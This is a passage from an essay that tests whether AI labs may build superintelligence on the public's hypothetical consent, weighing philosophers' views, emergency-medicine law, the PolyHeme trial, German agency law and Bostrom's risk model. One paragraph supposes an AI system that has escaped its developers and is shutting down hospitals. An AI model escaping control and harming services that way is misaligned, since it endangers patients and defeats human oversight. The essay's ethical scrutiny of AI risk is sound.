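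This is a fair reply to Thomson, but it shows only that hypothetical consent could help justify something, not that it does in any particular case. In one case from economics, it seems to add nothing. In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm in Common Law Adjudication*, Richard Posner (1980) argued that courts should prefer the rules that make society as a whole richest. According to Craswell's (1992) *Efficiency and Rational Bargaining in Contractual Settings*, Posner thought such rules were justified both because they were efficient and because it would be rational for all parties to consent to them.

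Suppose one rule about road accidents makes insurance cheaper for every driver than another rule would, but leaves a few victims without compensation. Before anyone knows who will be hurt, every driver may be better off choosing the first rule. On Posner's reasoning, if a driver later breaks his back and gets nothing, we can tell him that he would have agreed to the rule.

Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law, replied to Posner that the appeal to consent added nothing to the appeal to efficiency. Daniel Brudney (1991), in *Hypothetical consent and moral force*, concluded that arguments from hypothetical consent, as writers on law and economics use them, have "no moral force whatever". He did not reject hypothetical consent altogether, and drew on Rawls and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to ask when it would have some force.

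The move from step 3 to step 4 of the public-consent argument is almost the same as Posner's. The lab reasons that the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so rational people would take the bet, and therefore the public agrees in the sense that matters. Coleman's reply applies here too, because the lab infers the consent from the calculation. Someone who rejects the calculation has no reason to believe in the consent, and someone who accepts it doesn't need the consent.

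### Justifying a principle and taking someone's money

*Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) calls Dworkin's objection the "standard indictment" because so many philosophers accept it. Stark accepts it too, in cases like this one. If a woman agrees to pay a man $25 to weed her garden, he may insist on the money afterwards. But if he weeds it without asking, he has no right to demand $25 on the grounds that she would have agreed, even if that is true.

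But Stark thinks many philosophers apply the objection where it doesn't belong. Most moral duties, such as the duty not to hurt people, never depended on anyone's agreement. So when Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, it's no criticism to say that nobody agreed to the rules. He is explaining which principles people have reason to follow, not trying to imitate a promise, and what reasonable people would accept can be part of that explanation.

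Stark extends this to politics by separating two questions that people often treat as one: whether a political principle is justified, and whether citizens must obey it and the state may force them to. Hypothetical consent can help justify the principle, but it can't create a duty to obey or a right to use force. Consent can justify force only if people actually gave it: "Only actual consent sanctions coercion." She points out that Rawls himself did not base the duty to obey just institutions on a contract that citizens are imagined to have signed. He argued for it separately, as a natural duty of justice.

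A lab could borrow the first half of this by proposing a general principle, say that people may develop dangerous technologies when everyone stands to gain enough, and arguing that reasonable people would accept it. Even philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether they would, since it depends on how that approach treats risk. If they would, the farmer in Peru would have a reason to accept the principle, much as the woman with the garden may have a reason to want it weeded. But the lab is exposing the farmer to a chance of death, not just recommending a principle to her.

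The lab doesn't force the farmer to do anything, so a defender can fairly answer that Stark's point about coercion doesn't apply to labs. But the farmer can't avoid the risk either. She is in a worse position than the woman with the garden, who can at least shut the door on the man who wants $25.

### The patient who would have said no

Enoch thinks both objections prove too much, and he argues this with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose faith, in his example, forbids transfusions. Neither patient has consented or refused, and he stipulates that survival would be equally good for both. If only the good reasons for a transfusion mattered, the two cases should be morally the same, but they don't seem to be. Enoch isn't sure that the doctor must let the Christian Scientist die, only that there is a reason against treating her that doesn't apply to the first patient. The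 obvious way to describe the difference is that the first patient would have consented and the second would not.

To allow for this, Enoch grants the first four steps of the Transitivity Argument but denies that the fifth follows. He draws on multiple realizability, the idea from the philosophy of science that different underlying facts can produce the same higher-level fact. For example, different substances may dissolve in water because of quite different physical structures. If a plant can absorb a nutrient only when it is dissolved, the best explanation of why the plant absorbed it is that it dissolved. The nutrient's particular structure is a worse explanation, because a soluble nutrient with another structure would have been absorbed too.

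The patient might likewise have consented because she was afraid of dying, because she obeys doctors blindly, or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor needn't know which. If the doctor may go ahead whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reason, then the cases have in common that she would have agreed, and this helps justify the treatment. Real consent doesn't require a good reason either, as when a woman lends someone her ladder.

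This gives us a way to test whether a lab is really relying on what the public would say. Such a lab would have to stop if people would refuse, whatever their reasons, even if they simply dislike machines or think that building a superhuman mind is blasphemous. A lab that would carry on because it thinks these people have missed the point is relying on its own reasons for building AI.

Still, hypothetical consent may matter even if it never settles a question by itself, a point Enoch credits to the philosopher Arthur Kuflik. A boxer's consent, for instance, might make a punch less wrong without making it right. So if nearly everyone would in fact welcome the gamble, that would count in a lab's favour, and the gamble would be less wrong than if people were horrified by it.

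### Commitments and phobias

What someone would say on waking is not always the right guide. Enoch shows this with a man who is terrified of needles and would also refuse the transfusion if he were conscious. It seems fine to give it to him while he is unconscious, but at least more troubling to give it to the Christian Scientist.

Enoch explains the difference by the place that the fear and the faith have in the two people's lives. He rejects an appeal to what each would choose if rational, since we can suppose that perfect rationality would cure the woman of her faith as well as the man of his fear. He also rejects an appeal to how they would feel afterwards, since we can imagine a Christian Scientist who turns out to be perfectly happy about the transfusion. The man regards his fear as something that happens to him and would be glad to lose it, while the woman regards her faith as part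 of who she is. Borrowing from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Enoch puts this in terms of desires about desires. She wants to go on wanting to refuse, and he doesn't. A transfusion would override a wish in both cases, but in hers it would also be an attack on her self.

For Enoch, hypothetical consent matters most when the imagined conditions bring out a person's deep commitments and filter out wishes that she herself would disown. Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, defends the related idea that hypothetical consent spells out what follows from the principles at the core of someone's identity. If she breaks one of these principles, she damages her own understanding of herself. On Fox's account, the person enforces her own commitments, which would leave a company little role in holding her to them.

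A lab might use this to argue that curing childhood cancers serves most parents' deep commitment to their children's health, even if the parents are nervous about AI. Their nervousness would then be like a fear of needles. But a parent's fear that AI will kill her children comes from the same commitment as her hope that it will cure them, so she is unlikely to see it as a phobia she would be better off without. Other people believe that nobody should gamble with humanity's survival, and their conviction is as deep as the Christian Scientist's.

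### "If she were awake" and "if she were rational"

Estlund distinguishes two ways of appealing to hypothetical consent. One is to ask what a particular person would choose, given the attitudes she actually has. Suppose a saxophonist is in a coma. Surgeons can stop a disease from spreading by removing the fingers of his left hand, which would end his career. If they leave the fingers alone, he will never be able to sing again. To find out what he would consent to, his doctors have to learn how much he cares about the saxophone and how much about singing, rather than judge which outcome is better for him. In the terms of the first section, they are presuming his consent.

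At other times people give everyone the same imaginary aims, add a standard such as rationality or impartiality, and work out what anyone would choose. Estlund thinks Rawls does this. Rawls seems to ask what an ordinary man, Joe, would agree to in the original position, but he first replaces most of Joe's motives with a standard set, so the answer reveals nothing in particular about Joe. The method can still be used to work out what justice requires, but it doesn't justify telling Joe that he has in some sense agreed.

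Enoch draws a similar line between the conditions. "If she were conscious" only removes an obstacle that keeps the patient from expressing the will she already has. With "if he were rational", we may already be asking about the reasons for agreeing, which makes the Transitivity Argument much harder to resist. This depends a little on what "rational" means. We are still talking about his will if it means only that he is good at pursuing his own aims. But if it means that he responds to good reasons, then whoever decides which reasons are good has decided what he would say.

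The condition "if she were informed" can help or hurt a lab's case. Enoch describes a man about to step onto an unstable bridge. A passer-by who knows the danger but doesn't speak the man's language holds him back. The man objects, but he would change his plans if he understood. This is the most helpful case for a lab, because hypothetical consent may justify overriding an actual refusal. But the passer-by has to supply only one fact, that the bridge is unsafe. The man's aims stay the same, and he presumably doesn't want to fall into a river. When an interpreter arrives, the passer-by can explain, and the man can decide.

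Adding "if the public understood AI as we do" assumes much more. The lab would have to supply forecasts of how likely the cures and the disaster are, and a view about how much danger the cures are worth. The people who know most about AI, such as LeCun and Coxon, disagree about all of this. Since knowing what the builders know doesn't make the builders agree, it can't guarantee that the farmer in Peru would agree with the lab. To get a "yes" from her, the lab has to imagine her with its leaders' forecasts and appetite for risk, so the answer reflects its leaders' views.

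### Who has the last say

To determine when hypothetical consent can replace actual consent, Enoch asks why actual consent matters. He finds two reasons, both of which people call autonomy. The first, which he calls nonalienation, is having one's life accord with one's deep commitments. This is the value at stake in the Christian Scientist's case. The second is sovereignty, or having the final say over one's own affairs.

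Enoch illustrates sovereignty with a family dinner. His daughter, who worries about his health, sometimes won't pass him the salt. He may be touched, but if he insists and she still refuses, she wrongs him slightly. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but he objects because what goes on his dinner is his decision.

Hypothetical consent can answer the concern about alienation. If a doctor treats an unconscious woman in line with her own commitments, those commitments still guide her life. But hypothetical consent can't answer the concern about sovereignty. Enoch argues that once someone has made a decision that is theirs to make, what they would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. He also describes a composer whose score seems to contain a mistake. An editor who corrects it may well be doing what she wants. But if she insists that it isn't a mistake, he can't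 change it and claim to respect her authority over the piece, even if he thinks the change serves her deeper aims.

Enoch thinks people care about both kinds of autonomy in politics, and he is especially confident that they care about sovereignty. He grants that it would count in favour of a dictator's policies if they fit everyone's deep commitments perfectly, but the people would still have no say. He finds it "entirely ludicrous" to force a policy on an opponent and tell her that her liberty is intact because she would accept the policy under the right hypothetical conditions. He concludes that attempts to found political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

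This point applies to labs even though they don't govern anyone. It holds at the dinner table too, because what matters is whether the decision belongs to the person it affects. Not every risk seriously raises that question, since people drive past one another's houses every day without asking. But a chance of death as large as some AI builders expect does raise it. If a grown woman has the last say over how much salt she eats, it would be strange if she had no say over whether to take that risk.

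The defender has a better reply, comparing the public to the unconscious patients. Enoch says that once a patient is unconscious, sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way, because she can't decide anything. That is why doctors may treat the man who fears needles, under rules medicine has developed for such emergencies. If nobody can ask eight billion people, perhaps the public is in the same position.

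Unlike an unconscious patient, members of the public can say whether they consent. Collecting eight billion answers is difficult, but each person can give one, and many can vote, petition or write to a newspaper. Having too little time to ask everyone is a serious problem, but it is different from a patient being unable to answer. Nor can a lab always assume that people would have wanted it to guess. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book to anyone who asked, but would resent anyone who took it without asking. Many people may feel the same way about decisions that affect humanity's future.

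Refusal makes things harder for the lab. Enoch thinks a refusal doesn't always settle what to do, and that it may be permissible to give the transfusion to the man who fears needles even while he is awake and saying no, since it would save his life. But the doctor would then be overriding the man's decision for his own good, and couldn't claim to have his consent. A lab that goes ahead despite refusals is in the same position, except that it also stands to make a great deal of money.

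### Refusals that may not count

In another defence, *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) notes that some consent is void, such as a signature given at gunpoint, and asks why a refusal should always have force, however bad it is.

Estlund imagines a plane crash in which a flight attendant, trying to help the injured, tells a passenger named Joe that she needs him to do as she says. Joe refuses. If there is no authority without consent, Joe may have other duties to the injured, but he has escaped any duty to follow her orders by behaving despicably. Estlund finds this hard to believe. He proposes that because it was wrong of Joe to refuse, his refusal is void, and he is under her authority just as if he had agreed. If she tells him to fetch bandages and he correctly thinks that water is more urgent, he should normally fetch the bandages anyway. Estlund calls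 this "normative consent". It depends on what a person would have been morally required to agree to, whatever he would in fact have said.

The theory also covers people who were never asked. Estlund argues that if a person's refusal would have been void, that person loses nothing by not getting the chance to refuse. A lab could use this argument by saying that millions of people are dying of diseases that AI might cure, that it would be wrong to stand in the way, and that any refusal, actual or imagined, is therefore void.

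The second objection applies here too, with more force. Gopal Sreenivasan pressed it against Estlund in a 2009 article, "Oh, But You Should Have". If Joe ought to agree because people are hurt and the attendant knows what she is doing, then those facts seem to be enough to put him under her authority, without any appeal to the agreement he ought to have given. Estlund answers that whether Joe must accept a new authority is a different question from whether he is already under one, so facts that settle the first needn't directly settle the second. Enoch, who is otherwise friendly to hypothetical consent, thinks this version is especially vulnerable to the objection because the imagined conditions are themselves moral. We have to know what the right thing is before we can work out what Joe would say if he did it.

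In *Consent & Its Cousins*, William Edmundson (2011) also doubts that normative consent can explain the duty to obey a state, but for a different reason. He thinks it has too few of the features that make ordinary consent valuable. Even so, Estlund's judgement about Joe is hard to reject, and a lab could use it without refuting every critic, provided that the public resembles Joe. But Joe refuses a small effort that would help people already hurt in a crash the attendant didn't cause, while the farmer in Peru would be refusing to let a company endanger her life. It is hard to see what would be wrong with her refusal.

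Estlund himself also limits the theory, noting that wrongful refusals often still count. Someone who has borrowed a friend's car several times may be wrong to refuse to lend hers in return, but the friend still may not take it. A spouse who refuses sex may be breaking a promise, but the refusal still stands. In his contrasting example, a roommate never lets anyone play the stereo. After a while, the roommate's refusals stop counting, and the others may put on some music.

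The stereo example is the closest of these to what a defender of the labs has in mind, since one stubborn person shouldn't be able to silence a whole house forever. But the others did have to ask first, and they impose only noise on the roommate. Estlund suggests that refusals keep their force when they protect a person's body or property from interference. He isn't certain that this is the right place to draw the line, but he is clear that when a refusal of authority is void, the person who refused has a duty to obey, and that this doesn't give anyone permission to do anything to him.

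In the later chapter, Estlund adds that people seem to have a stronger interest in not being interfered with than in avoiding duties. He says that he can't yet fully explain why, and that the theory needs more work on this point before anyone should accept it. But if people do have this stronger interest, the theory would at most require the farmer in Peru to follow reasonable instructions in an emergency. It would not permit anyone to put her life at risk without asking her, or after she had said no.

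## When do medicine and law act on presumed consent?

Doctors treat unconscious strangers every day, although philosophers still disagree about whether hypothetical consent justifies anything. Researchers who test emergency treatments and neighbours who find a burst pipe may also have to act without consent. Courts, regulators and legislatures have therefore made rules for acting on behalf of people who have not agreed. We can use these rules to test step 2 of the public-consent argument, that hypothetical agreement can replace actual agreement.

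### Treating an unconscious patient

A doctor who operates on a conscious adult without her permission normally wrongs her, even if the operation succeeds. But if the patient is unconscious and needs urgent treatment, the doctor may go ahead. American courts often justify this exception as implied consent, assuming that a reasonable person would want to be saved, while English judges have relied on necessity and the patient's best interests.

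Lord Goff, a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set out the limits of the English exception in *In re F* (1989). The case concerned a woman whose mental disability left her unable to consent to an operation. Lord Goff said that a helper may act only when there is a need to and it isn't practicable to communicate with the person being helped, and must do what a reasonable person would do in that person's best interests. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient wakes up. She may repair a ruptured spleen, but she should leave a harmless mole for the patient to decide about later. No one may step in when a more suitable person is available and willing to act, or when they know it is against the patient's wishes.

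A Canadian doctor broke that last rule. In 1979 a car crash in Ontario left Georgette Malette unconscious and bleeding badly. A nurse found a card in her purse saying she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood in any circumstances. The doctor, David Shulman, thought she would die without blood and gave her transfusions anyway. She recovered and sued him. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld a $20,000 award against him, although the trial judge had found that the transfusions may well have saved her life. Shulman had wondered whether the card still reflected her wishes, but the court held that his doubts did not entitle him to ignore it.

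Malette's case is easier than that of Enoch's Christian Scientist, because Malette had already refused in writing. Researchers respect such refusals too. *Resuscitation with blood products in patients with trauma-related haemorrhagic shock*, a British trial of giving blood products to badly injured people before they reached hospital, excluded anyone the medical teams knew to have refused those products.

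### Experiments without consent

Consent to an experiment is harder to presume than consent to standard treatment. Almost everyone who is bleeding to death wants the standard treatment, but some people would not want a drug that may turn out to be useless or harmful. Yet doctors can't find better treatments for cardiac arrest or severe head injuries without trying them on people who can't consent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore created what its *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls a "narrow exception" to the requirement of informed consent.

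The exception is section 50.24 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, currently worded as in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that vets research on people, must find that a trial meets every condition, and a doctor with no other part in the trial must agree.

The patients must be in a life-threatening situation, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers must need the trial to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective. Running the trial with ordinary consent must also be impracticable.

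The rule requires that getting consent be unfeasible, and sets three tests for this. The patients' condition must prevent them from consenting. It must be necessary to start treatment before anyone with legal authority to decide for them could consent. And there must be no reasonable way to identify in advance the people who are likely to become eligible. This last test stops researchers from skipping consent just because patients are unconscious when they need treatment. For example, a hospital that wants to test a drug on patients whose hearts stop during a planned operation knows who is coming in for surgery, so it can ask them the week before.

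The trial must also offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit. Animal studies and other evidence must support that prospect, and the risks must be reasonable in light of the patients' condition and the standard treatment. Researchers can't endanger a patient only because the results will help other people later.

Even then, the researchers have to keep trying to ask. They must work out how long they have before the treatment would be too late, and commit to using that time to look for the patient's legal representative. If they can't find one, they must try to reach a relative and ask whether he or she objects. They must tell the patient about the trial as soon as they can, and the patient may leave at any time without penalty.

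Before the trial starts, the researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come, and publish their plans, including the risks and expected benefits. They must publish the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. If an IRB rejects a trial under the rule, the company or institution behind it must promptly tell the FDA and any other IRBs reviewing it, which makes it harder to hide the refusal and seek approval from a more lenient IRB.

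### The PolyHeme trial

The most disputed trial under this rule tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from human haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in blood. Ambulances did not carry blood, so paramedics gave bleeding patients salt water, which restores fluid volume but carries no oxygen. Northfield hoped PolyHeme would keep patients alive on the way to hospital.

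In *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock*, Moore, Moore and colleagues report on 714 injured patients with dangerously low blood pressure at 29 urban trauma centres. Paramedics gave each patient, at random, either PolyHeme or salt solution at the scene. In hospital, doctors gave blood to the salt-solution patients, but kept the others on PolyHeme, up to six units in the first 12 hours after injury, before giving them any blood.

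People who didn't want to be in the PolyHeme trial had to say so before they were hurt. The FDA's rule doesn't mention opting out in advance, but the trial's organisers offered bracelets that read "I Decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study", according to CBS News' *Substitute Blood, Without Consent*. The lead investigator, Ernest Moore, said only a few people had asked for one. At Duke University's hospital, people could opt out by notifying the trial site, according to Duke Health's *Results of Blood Substitute Trial Show No Survival Advantage to Trauma Patients*.

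Staff at Loyola University's hospital near Chicago took more than 20 steps to tell people nearby about the trial, including leaving information packs in schools and churches, setting up a website and a phone line, and holding two-hour public meetings. On average, zero to five people came to each meeting. Goodman (2004), in *Nonconsensual science*, wondered whether people who never expect to be in such a trial ignore the publicity, and so are never truly informed. Bioethics Today's *The Wonders of Polyheme...By Press Release* describes a phone survey of more than ten thousand people around Albany, New York, in which essentially nobody knew anything about the trial. People can't decline a trial they have never heard of, so we can learn almost nothing from the handful of bracelets about how many would have refused.

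Within 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme patients had died, compared with 9.6% of the others. Northfield's preliminary count, reported in FDAnews' *Deaths Reported Among Patients Given Northfield's Blood Substitute*, was 46 deaths among 349 PolyHeme patients and 35 among 363 others. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could have been due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out serious harm. A rough calculation from the percentages gives a plausible range from one fewer death per hundred patients on PolyHeme to about eight more.

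Moore and colleagues concluded that PolyHeme's benefits outweighed its risks for patients who need blood when none is available. The FDA disagreed and rejected PolyHeme in 2009 because the safety data suggested a higher risk of significant adverse events and the trial had missed its main goal. Northfield then shut down (Chemistry World, *Regulator ruling on artificial blood products causes companies to haemorrhage cash*). The trial's bad results don't show that it was wrong to run it, since trials are run to find out whether a treatment is safe and works. The ethical dispute began well before the results came in.

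The ethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson supported emergency research without consent and accepted the ambulance phase of this trial. But in an open letter to the review boards, they objected to what happened after patients reached hospital. Senator Charles Grassley (2006), who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, sent the letter to the FDA and asked officials to address it.

The ethicists argued that existing treatment was unsatisfactory in the ambulance, because salt water can't correct severe blood loss, but that doctors in the hospital had blood. Blood has its own dangers, and there was a reasonable hope that PolyHeme would avoid some of them, so the ethicists agreed that it made sense to compare the two, but only in patients who had consented. If "unsatisfactory" meant anything short of perfectly safe and effective, the exception to requiring consent would cover almost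 every trial. Hospital staff tried to get consent when patients arrived, but if nobody answered and nobody withdrew the patient, the experiment continued by default.

The ethicists also asked why the hospital phase lasted as long as 12 hours, when injured people usually reach hospital in under an hour. The median journey in this trial was 26 minutes. They suspected that the researchers were imitating battlefield conditions, where evacuation can take much longer. If so, civilians in American cities were running a risk for the benefit of soldiers overseas. Northfield's chief executive, Steven Gould, rejected their criticism. Some review boards had already refused to approve the trial for the reason the ethicists gave, but the three could not confirm that anyone had formally told the FDA or warned the other boards.

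The ethicists' criticism applies to any appeal to an emergency. Paramedics had a good reason to act without consent, but that reason no longer applied once patients reached the hospital, and the experiment continued anyway. A lab that took a dangerous step because it had no time to ask the public would face the same objection if it was still going ahead without asking a year later.

### What people say about being enrolled

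Researchers often consult a community by surveying it, so there is unusually good evidence about whether people approve of others presuming their consent. Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, collected every survey that researchers had sent to the FDA over two decades. They found surveys for 27 trials, answered by 42,448 people in the United States and Canada. The surveys used four versions of the question.

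| What the survey asked about | Approved | Rejected | Unsure, neutral or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the trial in the respondent's community | 86.5% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Enrolling the respondent | 73.0% | 15.7% | 11.4% |
| Enrolling a member of the respondent's family | 68.6% | 21.4% | 10.0% |
| The principle of research without consent | 58.4% | 24.8% | 16.8% |

The table shows how much the answers depend on the question. It doesn't show individuals changing their minds, because different groups answered different questions. A researcher could cite 86.5% to claim that people would agree. But step 2 of the public-consent argument concerns the principle that someone may go ahead without asking, and the figure for that was 58.4%, for trials of treatments meant to save the patient's own life. Nearly one person in six did not want to be enrolled, so presuming everyone's consent to a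 trial will be wrong for many of the people enrolled.

The surveys also underrepresented the people most likely to be enrolled in a trial. African Americans made up 16.7% of the people surveyed in the United States but 29.3% of those enrolled there. Men made up 42.9% of the people surveyed and 65.6% of those enrolled. Groups with more African Americans or more men tended to approve less. When the share of African Americans in a group was ten percentage points higher, the odds of approving the principle were about 30% lower. The averages in the table may therefore overstate support among the people who bore the risk. Feldman and colleagues point out that the FDA has never said how much approval a trial needs.

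*Community Consultation and Public Disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* describes a more recent consultation, for a trial of sedatives. Of 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms, 92% "agreed with or were indifferent to" running the trial without prior consent. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts people who didn't mind as well as people who said yes.

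The most encouraging evidence for presumed consent comes from people who were in a trial. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* reports interviews with 93 patients and family members after a trial of giving plasma to injured people on the way to hospital. None of them had known that they could opt out. Yet 90.3% were glad to have been in the trial, before hearing how it had turned out, and only 8.6% said they would have opted out if they had known. The researchers' guess that people would consent was right about nine times in ten, and they could check it afterwards by asking the patients, or the families of those who had died.

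### Looking after an absent person's affairs

Many European legal systems have a more general rule for people who help without permission, which Roman lawyers called *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another's affairs. If a storm damages a house while its owner is abroad, a neighbour may pay for emergency repairs and claim the cost from the owner later. According to Jansen's *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* (2012), lawyers from the 18th century onwards understood the rule as an imaginary contract, in which the helper intends to act for the owner and the law presumes that the owner agrees. Economists have given a similar account, in which the law supplies the contract the two would have made if bargaining had not been so costly.

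This rule is about as close a legal parallel as a lab could find for its claim. But Jansen adds that lawyers who explained the rule in this way always confined it to preventing harm, because nobody has to put up with interventions that are merely useful. The neighbour may patch the roof but not add a conservatory, even if it would raise the value of the house. English and American law have no general rule of this kind and help the neighbour only in specific circumstances.

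Germany's version is in sections 677 to 687 of its Civil Code, under the title *Agency without specific authorisation*. The helper must act as the other person's interests require, taking into account that person's actual or presumed will (section 677). He must tell the person as soon as he can and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous (section 681). If he should have realised that the person would not want his help, he must pay for any resulting damage, even if he was otherwise careful (section 678).

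A lab might want to rely on some of the exceptions. A helper trying to avert a danger to the other person is liable only for intentional harm or gross negligence (section 680). And an objection doesn't count if the helper is carrying out one of the objector's own legal duties and it is in the public interest that this be done in time (section 679). For example, if a homeowner is legally bound to clear ice from the pavement and refuses, a neighbour may do it and send him the bill. Section 679 concerns only a legal duty that the objector already has. A lab could say that progress against disease is in the public interest too, but the farmer in Peru has no legal duty to accept a chance of extinction.

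The Civil Code is also strict with someone who knowingly treats another person's business as his own without any right to it, who can be made to hand over what he gained (section 687). Jansen notes that people need more protection from selfish interveners than from well-meaning ones.

European legal scholars proposed a shared set of rules in the Draft Common Frame of Reference (Study Group on a European Civil Code and Acquis Group, *Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law*, 2009). No parliament has adopted it, and Jansen criticised the Study Group's earlier draft on this subject for building everything around rescues. Still, Book V states the duty to ask more plainly than the German code does. The helper must mainly intend to benefit the other person and must have a reasonable ground for acting. He has no such ground if he passed up a reasonable opportunity to find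 out what the other person wanted, or if he knew or should have known that the person was against his help.

Being away from home is therefore not enough to let other people act for you. The philosopher Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, imagines students who raid his bookshelf while he is at a conference. He might have agreed to lend them the books, but that doesn't make the raid legitimate. Lillehammer thinks hypothetical consent sometimes has force, though, as when someone is forgetful or distracted. The leaking roof differs from the bookshelf because the owner will suffer serious damage if the neighbour waits.

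### A lab under the same conditions

These rules come from different countries and deal with different problems, but they have a good deal in common.

| Condition | Unconscious patient | Emergency research in the US | Absent person's affairs | AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone ask the people affected? | Not until the patient wakes | Not in time, but researchers must try to reach relatives | Not in time, or the helper must wait | Yes, though it would take months or years |
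| Is delay fatal or very harmful? | Yes, often within minutes or hours | Yes, within a period the researchers must define | Yes, or the helper must wait | Many people will die of disease in the meantime, but over years |
| What if there is a known objection? | The doctor may not presume consent | The patient stays out of the trial | The helper pays for any damage | Many people object publicly, and none of them can opt out |
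| Who runs the risk? | A patient already in danger | Patients already in danger | The person whose affairs need attention | Everyone, including healthy children |
| Who checks? | The patient on waking, and the courts | An IRB, the FDA and an independent committee | The person on returning, and the courts | Mainly the lab itself |

Many people are known to object to labs building superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 100,000 people have signed, though opinion polls are better evidence of how many people object. Like Malette, the signatories have said in writing what they don't want. A hospital can respect one patient's card and still treat other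 patients, but a lab can't build superintelligence for some people without also exposing the signatories to the risk.

A defender can fairly answer, as Häggström grants, that nobody could build anything large if every affected person had a veto. The problem doesn't arise in medicine because each patient decides only for herself. When people can only decide together, we need a fair way to combine their answers, such as a vote, but this doesn't allow a lab to treat the objectors as if they had agreed.

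### The people who die while we wait

The defender's best argument is that delay could be deadly. About 60 million people die every year, most of them from age-related illnesses. If superintelligence could cure those illnesses, each year spent asking for permission might lead to tens of millions of deaths among people who never consented to the delay. On this view, humanity is like the patient in the ambulance. Ordinary medicine is like the salt water, which keeps the patient alive a little longer, and superintelligence is the only treatment that might save the patient. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery for a fatal condition relies on the same idea. American regulators already let doctors expose unconscious people to a serious risk of death without asking when the alternative is bad enough, as they did with PolyHeme.

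This is a serious argument, because the deaths are real and a cure for ageing would be an enormous good. But the paramedic acts without asking because she can't get an answer before the patient dies. Most people alive today will still be alive after a year of public debate and a vote. If the vote delayed the cures by a year, some people would die because of it, but they could take that risk into account when they voted, and a 75-year-old with heart disease may well vote to hurry.

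The labs have also had plenty of time to ask for consent. OpenAI has been working toward AGI since 2015 and could have started asking the public then without stopping its research. Under the FDA's rule, researchers must show that they had no reasonable way to identify eligible people in advance. A lab couldn't show this, because it knows that its experiment will include everybody.

Counting ageing as an emergency has a further problem. If being mortal is enough to put someone in a life-threatening situation, then everyone is always in one, and researchers would never need consent to test anything that might lengthen life. Suppose a company invents a drug that may stop ageing but has a 10% chance of killing whoever takes it. Nobody would let the company put the drug in the water supply on the grounds that ordinary medicine is unsatisfactory and people are dying every day. Each of us may decide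 whether to take such a drug, and a terminally ill patient might reasonably say yes. Kipnis, King and Nelson made a similar point about blood, that a treatment can be imperfect without being so bad that doctors may stop asking for consent.

A lab might instead hope for approval afterwards, like that of the patients who were glad to have been in the plasma trial. German law allows for something similar, since a person who later approves of a helper's intervention has to reimburse him as if it had been justified from the start. But this works only because someone is still there to object if the guess was wrong, as Malette did when she woke up and took her doctor to court. Nobody could do that if a lab guessed wrong about superintelligence and everyone died.

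A lab could meet the conditions in a real emergency. Suppose an AI system has escaped from its developers and is shutting down hospitals, and a lab can stop it within the hour, but only by taking down part of the internet. This would do people some harm, and there would be no time to ask them. The lab could reasonably presume that they would want it to act, just as the neighbour presumes that the flat's owner wants the tap turned off. It would then have to tell everyone what it had done and hand over to the public authorities as soon as they could take charge.

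## Is the gamble in the public's interest?

A lab that can't claim to be acting in an emergency can still claim that people would be better off if it went ahead, which is step 3 of the public-consent argument. The most detailed attempt to weigh the benefits against the danger is Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, asks how soon people alive today should want superintelligence and concludes that even a high chance of disaster is often worth accepting.

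### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, as some critics do, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, and nobody alive today is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, she can expect to live a few more months, with a risk of dying that is small on any one day but adds up. The operation might kill her, but if it works she gains many years in better health. Whether she should have it, and when, depends partly on how she feels about risk and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

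Bostrom bases his calculations on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what anyone chooses. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work.

Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He estimates that the average person has about 40 years left without it. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone with the same chance m of dying every year lives 1/m years on average, or about 1,400 years here. Bostrom calls this estimate conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections.

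Now suppose that launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once. People who launch can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, and people who don't can expect 40. Launching gives the longer life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom also gives a general version. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching then gives people more quality-adjusted life if

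x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

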